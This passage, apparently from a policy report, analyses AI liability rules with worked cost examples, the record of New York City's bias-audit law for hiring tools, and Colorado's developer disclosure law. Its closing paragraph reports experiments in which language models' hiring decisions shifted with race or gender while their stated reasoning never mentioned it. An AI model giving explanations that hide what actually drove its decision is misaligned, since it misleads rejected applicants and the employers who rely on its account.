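Under negligence, each party can avoid liability completely by taking care. A court would expect testing, because it costs 25 and prevents 40 of harm, and monitoring, because it costs 18 and prevents 30. If the deployer monitors but the developer does not test, the developer alone is at fault and would expect to pay 70, so it would rather spend 25 on testing. If the developer tests but the deployer does not monitor, the deployer would expect to pay 60, so it would rather spend 18 on monitoring. Both therefore take care, and the total cost of care and expected harm falls to 73.

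That result can leave an injured person without compensation, because even with both precautions there is a 3 per cent chance of harm, and nobody has to pay for it if nobody was negligent. *Liability for Robots* proposes "manufacturer residual liability", in which a negligent robot operator or victim bears the loss and the manufacturer pays when neither was negligent. With the numbers above, that would also bring the total down to 73. The deployer would monitor to avoid being negligent, and the developer would test because it would have to compensate the injured person for any remaining harm.

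Full strict liability for the deployer can also bring the total to 73, but only if the deployer can observe the testing. The deployer would monitor in either case, because monitoring costs it 18 and saves it 30. Testing would save it another 40, so it would be willing to pay the developer 30 to test. But if the deployer cannot tell whether the developer tested, the developer could take the money and do nothing. A sensible deployer would therefore not pay for testing, and the total would be 88.

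| Rule | Developer tests | Deployer monitors | Total expected cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | No | 100 | Injured person |
| Strict, half each | No | No | 100 | Both companies |
| Strict, all on developer | Yes | No | 85 | Developer |
| Strict, all on deployer, testing hidden | No | Yes | 88 | Deployer |
| Strict, all on deployer, testing visible | Yes | Yes | 73 | Deployer |
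| Negligence for each | Yes | Yes | 73 | Injured person |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Yes | Yes | 73 | Developer |

The row for full developer liability assumes that the developer cannot check whether its customers monitor. If it could, it might require monitoring in the contract, and full developer liability would then also reach 73.

The example favors negligence partly because it assumes that courts can always tell who took care. In *The law and economics of AI liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2023) point out that fault is hard to prove when producers could not easily foresee an error, and that it is hard to define how much monitoring users owe. Suppose an injured person could prove only one time in three that the developer had skipped the test. The developer's expected bill for skipping it would fall from 70 to about 23, and it would save money by not testing.

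### One test for many customers

If the developer in this example has ten customers with the same risk instead of one, a single test still costs 25 but now prevents 400 of expected harm. The developer would test even if it bore only 7 per cent of the liability. Each deployer still has to do its own monitoring, which saves it money only if it bears more than 60 per cent of the liability. A split of 70 per cent to the deployer and 30 per cent to the developer would now lead both to take care, at a cost of 50.50 per customer. With an equal split, the developer would test but the deployers would not monitor.

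This is the best economic argument for giving developers some liability, and it does not require giving them most of it. But it assumes that one test works equally well for every customer. The experiments with Meta's company details showed that a model's bias can depend on the employer, so the benefit of a central test will often be smaller than this assumption implies.

If developers bear no liability, customers may still buy too little safety from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. Only the agencies suffer when the chatbot gives bad advice. The provider benefits from safety by charging more for a safer model, and its return grows with the number of customers.

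Even so, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it negotiates a fee with each customer separately and gets only part of what its work is worth to them. The customers would gain as a group from paying it more, but negotiating separately does not lead them to do so. By contrast, competition generally pushes the agencies' own spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

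### When users cannot see how accurate the model is

In the worked example, it made a difference of 15 whether the deployer could observe the developer's work. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies the same problem in more detail. In its model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays better but may injure someone else. The expert can buy advice from an AI system. When the system is reliable, its advice is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is no better than a coin toss.

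The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable than the baseline technology, but the expert cannot see whether it has. The expert can pay to check the system's advice, which sometimes reveals a hallucination. If the risky option injures someone, the expert's reputation suffers no matter who pays the damages.

If the expert is liable, it checks the advice and chooses between the options as is best for society, given how reliable the system is. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If they could see it, making the expert liable would give the best possible result for both the expert's decisions and the developer's investment.

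If the developer is liable, it invests, but less than would be ideal, because it ignores some of the benefit to the expert. The expert also becomes less careful, and follows every favourable recommendation without checking if they care little about their reputation. An expert who cares a lot may avoid the AI altogether, because they expect that they wouldn't check its advice and fear the damage to their reputation if it is wrong.

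Which rule is better depends on how reliable the AI already is. Making the expert liable can be better only if checking is worth its cost and the AI's baseline reliability is neither very low nor very high. With the values De Chiara and colleagues use for one of their graphs, a liable expert ignores the AI if it is less than about 14 per cent reliable, checks its advice up to about 89 per cent, and trusts it above that. Making the expert liable gives the better result up to about 65 per cent. Above that, making the developer liable is better, even where a liable expert would still check the advice.

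These percentages are illustrative, not estimates for any real product. But they show why the right rule could change as AI improves. Human checking adds less when the system is rarely wrong, while the developer still needs a reason to improve it. When the risky option would be worth taking even without advice, making the developer liable is always the better rule in the model.

They also consider two compromises. The first makes the developer pay only if the expert checked the advice. This leads to more checking than is worthwhile, but it reduces the number of cases in which full liability for the expert is best. The second splits the cost between the developer and the expert. Giving the expert a larger share improves checking but weakens the developer's incentive to invest, so the best split depends on whether poor checking or underinvestment is the worse problem.

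The model fits medicine better than hiring. It assumes that the safe option harms nobody, but an employer's safe option is usually to reject a doubtful applicant, which is how a screening tool does much of its harm. An employer also loses little reputation over a good candidate it never interviewed. The problem of hidden quality does carry over to hiring. Employers will not pay for accuracy they cannot observe, so developers may have little reason to supply it if employers bear all the liability.

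### When a weak safety rule backfires

A regulator can require a minimum level of safety in advance instead of making companies pay after harm occurs, but it then has to decide whom to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement that applies only to the deployer can make the final product less safe.

Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table works through this version with the revenue split equally:

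| Minimum safety level | Safety after developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. When the law requires the specialist to bring safety to 0.49, the developer can stop investing because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then makes the entire investment and barely breaks even. It does no more than the law requires, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

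The last row shows why companies might welcome regulation. Both earn more when both have to invest more, but without a legal requirement, neither could rely on the other to do so. If the developer built a safer model because the specialist had promised to invest more, the specialist would do better to break the promise and invest less.

Safety falls by only 0.01 in this example. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the companies share the revenue in this simple model, some weak requirement will backfire. A requirement can backfire only if it is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway.

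Tsoy does not find the effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so neglecting safety lowers the fees it can charge. In the earlier model, the companies agree on their shares first, so the developer can cut its spending without losing its percentage.

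Real contracts can resemble either case. A vendor with a long contract at a fixed price has more room to cut back on safety than one that must win its customers again every year. The backfiring result is therefore a good reason to be wary of weak duties that apply only to deployers, but it doesn't show that such duties usually reduce safety. Tsoy finds that minimum standards for either side raise investment in safety, but that very strict ones can slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

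### What the models leave out

All these models assume that someone notices the harm. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved, let alone that it was biased. If only half of the injured people in the worked example claimed compensation, testing would save a fully liable developer with one customer only 20, less than the 25 it costs, so the developer would not test. Low claim rates therefore weaken strict liability in the same way as splitting it does. A regulator that inspects tools before anyone complains can partly make up for this, though Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator achieves.

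The models also assume that the companies can pay. A small vendor that one large judgment would bankrupt has less to fear from further judgments. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either side could not afford full compensation, and that regulation before harm occurs might then be necessary.

Courts are less predictable than the models suggest, especially when a jury has to divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue in which juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in places where doing so would bar them from recovering anything. This suggests that some jurors choose percentages with the result in mind, which matters for any rule that divides damages by fault, as Colorado's new AI law does.

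Most of the models also include only two kinds of company. The résumé example has three, and the vendor in the middle can fail both to test the model it buys and to warn the employer. Each extra company makes it harder to give them all a large enough share of strict liability to justify taking care.

Finally, the law has purposes other than minimising total cost. Judged by total cost alone, a precaution in the worked example that cost 31 and prevented 30 of harm would be wasteful, even if the harm was discrimination and the company could easily afford the 31. Under disparate-impact law, an employer whose tool passes a cost-benefit test can still lose if it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

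## New York City's bias audit law and what it produced

Employers bought hiring tests from outside publishers long before they bought AI, and US regulators had to decide when a buyer could rely on the seller's evidence. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, an employer whose test has an adverse impact needs a validation study, which shows that the test measures or predicts something important to the job. Section 7 allows the employer to use the publisher's study instead of running its own, subject to conditions. If the study links scores to job performance, it must clearly show that the test is valid, cover people who did substantially the same work as the employer's staff, and check that the test is fair to the main groups in the employer's labour market.

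The employer is still responsible if the study falls short, so the Guidelines tell buyers to make sure the publisher has the evidence and will hand it over. Advertising and testimonials do not count as evidence. The National Law Review noted in 2026 that the Guidelines' term "selection procedure" is broad enough to cover AI screening tools.

These rules may not last much longer, since the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 also rejected the validation requirements as far stricter than Title VII, and would presume common selection procedures lawful. The Guidelines remained in the federal code after the opinion, according to an article on Mondaq. OPM dropped them from its own regulations effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the change's practical impact on private employers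 as limited.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools. The audit is simpler than a validation study. It compares results between groups but does not test whether the scores predict job performance, so a tool that scored applicants at random would usually do well.

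### Which tools count

The law covers what it calls automated employment decision tools. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law (DCWP), sets out the definition. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must help an employer make employment decisions. It must also "substantially assist" or replace human discretion, which under the city's rules means that the employer does one of the following:

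- relies on the tool's score or ranking alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Screening applicants counts as an employment decision, but searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply does not, because the people involved have not yet applied for a particular job.

The employer in the earlier example, which rejects everyone who scores below 70 without reading their applications, would need an audit. Another employer that buys the same tool but gives its score the same weight as a work sample and an interview would not, even though the model, the prompt and the scores are identical. Each employer decides for itself whether the law requires it to have an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

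This part of the law was controversial from the start. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the final version of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law was too broad. Civil society groups, which included some of the researchers, often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

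### Who arranges the audit and what it measures

The employer must make sure an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. DCWP's guide says the vendor is "not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, but the legal duty stays with the employer.

Groves and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Most vendors are probably based outside New York, which limits the city's power over them, and employment law generally concerns employers' decisions.

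Auditors must not work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The city doesn't approve or license auditors. The law also doesn't give them a specific right to access the vendor's system or data.

If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

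The law uses race and sex categories from a federal workforce report that may be discontinued. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to end the reporting requirement, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

Because the audit uses the median, it can miss the effect of the employer's cut-off. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women in the earlier example score above the median, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.82. But the employer's actual ratio would be about 0.93 with a cut-off of 50, and 0.6 with a cut-off of 85.

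The employer must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website or link to one there. The summary gives the rates and ratios, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, but the employer does not have to offer every candidate a human review instead.

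### After a bad result

The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result. If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.5, the employer must publish it but can keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, so an applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

The city can penalize an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to get an audit, publish it or notify candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days) and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a bad result might therefore decide that hiding it is cheaper than publishing it, especially if the employer doesn't expect the city to check.

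### Few published audits

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had reports and 12 had notices.

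These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. If the students found no report, the employer might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the report where the students did not look, or sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Or it might have broken the law by skipping the audit or hiding the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

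The researchers also contacted employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most tools may have performed that well, but employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, though this evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results on a large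 scale.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), later assembled a larger collection by searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This fits with the earlier figure of nine in 386, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low one to count. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

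Auditors also applied the law's simple formula differently. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some excluded very small groups as the comparison, since their rates can be high by chance.

Audits are supposed to be annual, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same URL as the old one, which erased the old one. Outsiders could compare the two years only because the researchers had saved copies.

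### Vendors that withhold data

To learn how the audits worked in practice, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. The employer typically hires the auditor, but the vendor may hold the scores the auditor needs, and the law does not require the vendor to provide them.

One auditor described vendor cooperation as "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying with the NYC law" and said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had prevented access. Some auditors got around this with databases or APIs that gave them limited access to the data.

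Some employers also caused problems by giving auditors little data until early results suggested that something was wrong. One employer had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of the US population is. Auditors said that people in the field often guessed race or sex from names, which DCWP does not allow. The city also gave little guidance on sampling, and one auditor said that a dishonest auditor could pick records that made the tool look good.

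Interviewees also disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought an auditor could advise a client on improving its tool, while others thought an auditor should only assess it. In finance, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. For some early audits in New York, the auditor was another department of the employer, although DCWP's guide says that people who work for the employer are not independent.

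Sixteen interviews cannot show how often vendors refused to cooperate, and some of the city's active auditors declined to take part. But the interviewees' accounts fit the law's incentives, because a vendor that provides data takes a legal and commercial risk, while the employer faces the penalty if there is no audit.

### Pooled data and test data

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

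As the earlier example of warehouse and office staff showed, pooling can create a disparity that no single employer has. It can also hide a real one. Suppose employer A is much larger than employer B:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 540 of 1,100 (49%) | 520 of 1,100 (47%) | 0.96 |

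Employer B can publish the ratio of 0.96 and comply with the law, even though it selects men at twice the rate of women. Its gap of 20 percentage points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a woman applying to employer B would not learn about it from the audit.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. DCI Consulting Group carried out all of these audits, and they seemed to include some of the same results. The researchers could not establish why, but the city's rules on pooling data could explain the overlap without any breach of the law.

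Pooling helps small employers, whose own figures may be too noisy to be informative. The auditor could keep that benefit by publishing the pooled ratio alongside the employer's own. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested going further and requiring vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools.

An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data. The only requirement DCWP set for test data was an explanation of where it came from. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75 per cent used data from real applicants and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source for the other 9 per cent.

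Some of the test data was almost worthless. Gerchick and colleagues found one case in which auditing replaced applicants' scores with random numbers. In a large sample, about half of every group would then score above the median, however biased the real tool was. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

### Missing race and sex data

Even an audit of one employer's real applicants can be misleading if many of them did not state their race or sex. The auditor must report the number of such applicants but leaves them out of the ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants. In several audits, it was missing for far more applicants than the ratios included.

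The researchers calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies within these bounds:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower bound assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the tool rejected them. The upper bound assumes that they all belong to it and that the tool selected them. Say the tool selected 45 of 100 known women, and 50 applicants did not state their sex:

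- Reported rate: 45 / 100 = 0.45
- Lower bound: 45 / 150 = 0.30
- Upper bound: 95 / 150 = 0.63

If the rate for men is 0.50, the reported impact ratio is 0.90. If the men's rate stays fixed, as Gerchick and colleagues assume, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

The researchers applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is close to a worst case, and they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. In the example, if 25 of the 50 unknown applicants were women, the ratio could still be as low as 0.72.

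Auditors could often narrow the range with little effort. The employer may not know these applicants' sex, but it should know which of them the tool selected. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the women's rate must be between 0.35 (45 / 130) and 0.54 (65 / 120). Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants with unknown race or sex, which the law does not require.

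The published reports rarely conveyed this uncertainty. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review calling DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Timko and Schmidt summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

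DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To complain, an applicant would have to know that the employer used a covered tool and had not complied with the law. Complaining was also difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, the caller was told to complain to the employer.

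DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how companies posted results. DCWP had not followed its formal procedures for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, even though it had arranged for that help and knew its own expertise was limited.

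The 17 are potential violations, not court findings. But the comparison probably misses more serious problems. DCWP took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit would not have been on those lists.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and consult the technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

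In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for a low risk of penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a further study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

### What the law achieved

Several of the auditors interviewed thought the law had improved practice inside companies, despite its flaws. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the next ones better. Another said the audits had got clients to think about responsible AI and describe their system in a single document. Staff outside the technical team could then see that they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. Some employers that had been reluctant to share data gave auditors full access once the first results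 revealed a problem.

These auditors earn money from the law, and some found this wider advice more profitable than the audits. But Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, reach a similar view. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all.

The law also produced new public evidence. Researchers could expose the random test data and the missing applicants only because employers had to publish their audits. Few other laws have given outsiders so many test results for commercial AI tools in use.

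Nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination. The published figures are too incomplete to reveal a trend. An employer that stops using a tool may go back to recruiters who are more biased than the tool was, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

Other places have borrowed parts of the law. Connecticut's new rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's but require notices instead of audits. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Connecticut courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This could give employers an incentive to test their tools. New York's law lacks that incentive, since the main legal consequence of a good audit there is that the employer has to publish it.

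### Which failures come from putting the duty on employers

Groves and colleagues attribute the law's poor incentives partly to its decision to place all formal responsibility on employers, who usually do not build the tools or have the access that a thorough audit needs. They recommend that future laws consider duties for vendors and hiring platforms as well. But most of the problems in New York would remain if the city simply moved the same duty from employers to vendors:

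| Problem | Main cause | Would moving the duty to vendors help? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors withhold data from auditors | Only employers have a duty | Yes, for data that vendors hold |
| Employers decide that their tools are exempt | Scope depends on how each employer uses the score | Only with a new definition |
| Pooled results hide one employer's disparity | The city's rules on data | Only if vendors report each customer separately |
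| The audit ignores the employer's cut-off | Use of the median | No, and the vendor may not know the cut-off |
| Applicants' race or sex is unknown | Employers do not ask, or applicants do not answer | No |
| Employers keep using tools with bad results | The law requires no action | No |
| Violations go unnoticed | Weak enforcement | No |

A duty on vendors alone could make some audits less informative, because employers would have less reason to collect race and sex data or share it.

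Wright and colleagues suggest changing the law's definition to cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. The vendor and the employer would then both know at the time of sale whether the law applied, and employers could no longer exempt themselves by giving the score slightly less weight. The change would also cover tools that have little influence on hiring.

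Weak enforcement is partly to blame even for the problem of uncooperative vendors. The law bars employers from using a covered tool without an audit. If the city enforced that ban consistently, a vendor that refused to provide data would risk losing its New York customers, wherever the vendor was based. A small employer would not need much bargaining power, because every other customer in the city would be asking for the same data.

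That pressure is weak when an employer can call its tool exempt, use test data of any quality, or publish nothing with little risk of a penalty. Legally requiring vendors to supply data to their customers' auditors would address the problem more directly. The requirement would still need enforcement, but employers would no longer have to negotiate for information they need to comply with the law.

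## What the law makes developers tell deployers

New York required employers to audit their hiring tools but did not require vendors to help. Disclosure laws instead make the developer tell the deployer what it knows about a tool, so that the deployer can choose a suitable one, supervise it and explain its decisions to the people affected.

Suppose the vendor in the résumé example knows that its tool gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. If it tells the employer, the employer can buy a different tool or have a recruiter read every application with a gap. If the employer then tells a rejected applicant that software scored her work history, she can check whether the software had the right dates. Sending the same disclosure to 500 employers costs much less than having each of them test the tool.

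This can go wrong at every step. A vendor that never looked at career gaps has nothing to pass on, and one that did look may treat the result as a trade secret. The employer's HR department may not understand the document or even open it. An employer that reads the warning can still ignore it if nothing requires a response.

Colorado's 2024 act combined disclosure requirements with duties to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The law that replaced it keeps much of the disclosure but drops most of its other requirements.

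### The 2024 act and its repeal

The 2024 act would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. *SB 189*, Rice's comparison of the two laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the other duties. Developers would have had to document their tools for deployers, publish a summary of how they managed risks, and tell the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk management policy and a yearly impact assessment, which is a written review of the tool's purpose, risks and safeguards.

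The impact assessment would have given employers a reason to read the vendor's documents. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), an earlier version of the bill, required developers to supply what deployers needed to complete the assessment, as far as feasible. The duty of care covered foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so a developer could not have protected itself just by never testing.

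The act had critics in the party that passed it. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations" about its effects on innovation and competition. Five other prominent Democrats had similar concerns and in 2025 persuaded the legislature to delay it. One was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it. Polis then convened a working group to propose a version with fewer obligations for businesses. The senator who had sponsored the 2024 act put most of the group's proposals into a new bill, SB 26-189.

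In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so nobody will find out whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination.

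| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's documents | Intended use, known or foreseeable risks, training data, possible biases, performance | Intended use, known risks and limitations, categories of training data, instructions |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk management policy and yearly impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
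| Discrimination discovered | Report to the attorney general | No duty to report |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reason, the system's contribution, type and source of data | The tool's role, with more information on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* lists the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the old act. They were also the parts that required companies to act on a problem. An employer that learns from its vendor that a tool disadvantages women can keep using it without breaching the new act, although the employer may lose a discrimination case.

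### What the developer must provide

Section 1702 of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. The developer of a tool sold for consequential decisions must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data it used to train the tool, to the extent known
- the tool's known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
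- instructions for use, monitoring and human review, where applicable
- the information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to applicants.

The word "known" limits this duty considerably. If a vendor tests its tool and finds an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, it has a known risk to disclose. A competitor that never tested can truthfully say it knows of none, and its documentation will look better. This section gives developers no reason to test, though they have other reasons, including customers who ask for results and the threat of discrimination suits.

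The attorney general's office seems to have noticed the problem. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose any tests they ran, including the methods and results, and whether they should have to say so if they ran none. The second requirement would place almost no burden on developers, and would let an employer distinguish a tool with good test results from one with no test results.

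The developer must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance in ways relevant to its intended use. This test is stricter than the rule on limitations, because a developer cannot avoid the duty to notify by failing to consider what a new version might do. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Developers must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years.

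This could be the most useful part of the section for an employer that repeats its paired tests after each change. It addresses the silent updates described earlier, at least when the company that changes the tool counts as its developer. Even a vendor may not know that the general-purpose model it uses has changed.

The documents must be reasonably understandable to a deployer, but the developer may leave out trade secrets. A developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its notices must say so. The deployer then at least knows that something is missing and can ask about it before signing a contract.

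Section 1702 requires developers to inform deployers but does not mention vendors in between. The draft rules of August 2026 therefore add a "midstream developer", defined as a company that builds a covered tool into its own covered product and supplies that product to others (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft extends obligations to these companies. Whether a general-purpose model counts as a covered component depends on what its developer intended and knew.

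### What a rejected applicant learns

Section 1704 requires the employer to tell applicants about the tool before using it, and a prominent notice near the application form is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision to reject someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to ask for more information, such as the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

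The employer owes those further details only to the extent that the developer gave it the necessary information. This is fair to an employer that cannot see how the tool works, but it leaves the applicant without enough information if the developer supplies too little. She cannot sue the developer under the act to obtain the rest, because only the attorney general can enforce the developer's duty.

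The description of the tool's role has no such exception, and the draft rules rely on this. Under the August draft, an employer would break the rules if it could not explain how the tool influenced the decision, how it used the person's data and the principal reasons for an adverse result. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* concludes that a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado.

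This would restore something close to the "principal reason" that the 2024 act required. It would also give vendors a commercial incentive, probably stronger than the documentation duty, because no employer in the state could lawfully use a tool that gave no reasons.

The reasons an employer gives for a rejection still have to be true. A vendor could have its language model write a short explanation for every rejection, and the employer could send it out in good faith, but the explanation might be false. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models whose decisions changed with a candidate's race or gender never mentioned either in their reasoning. A rejected woman might read that she lacked leadership experience when the same résumé with a man's name would have passed, and someone would have to test the tool to find that out.

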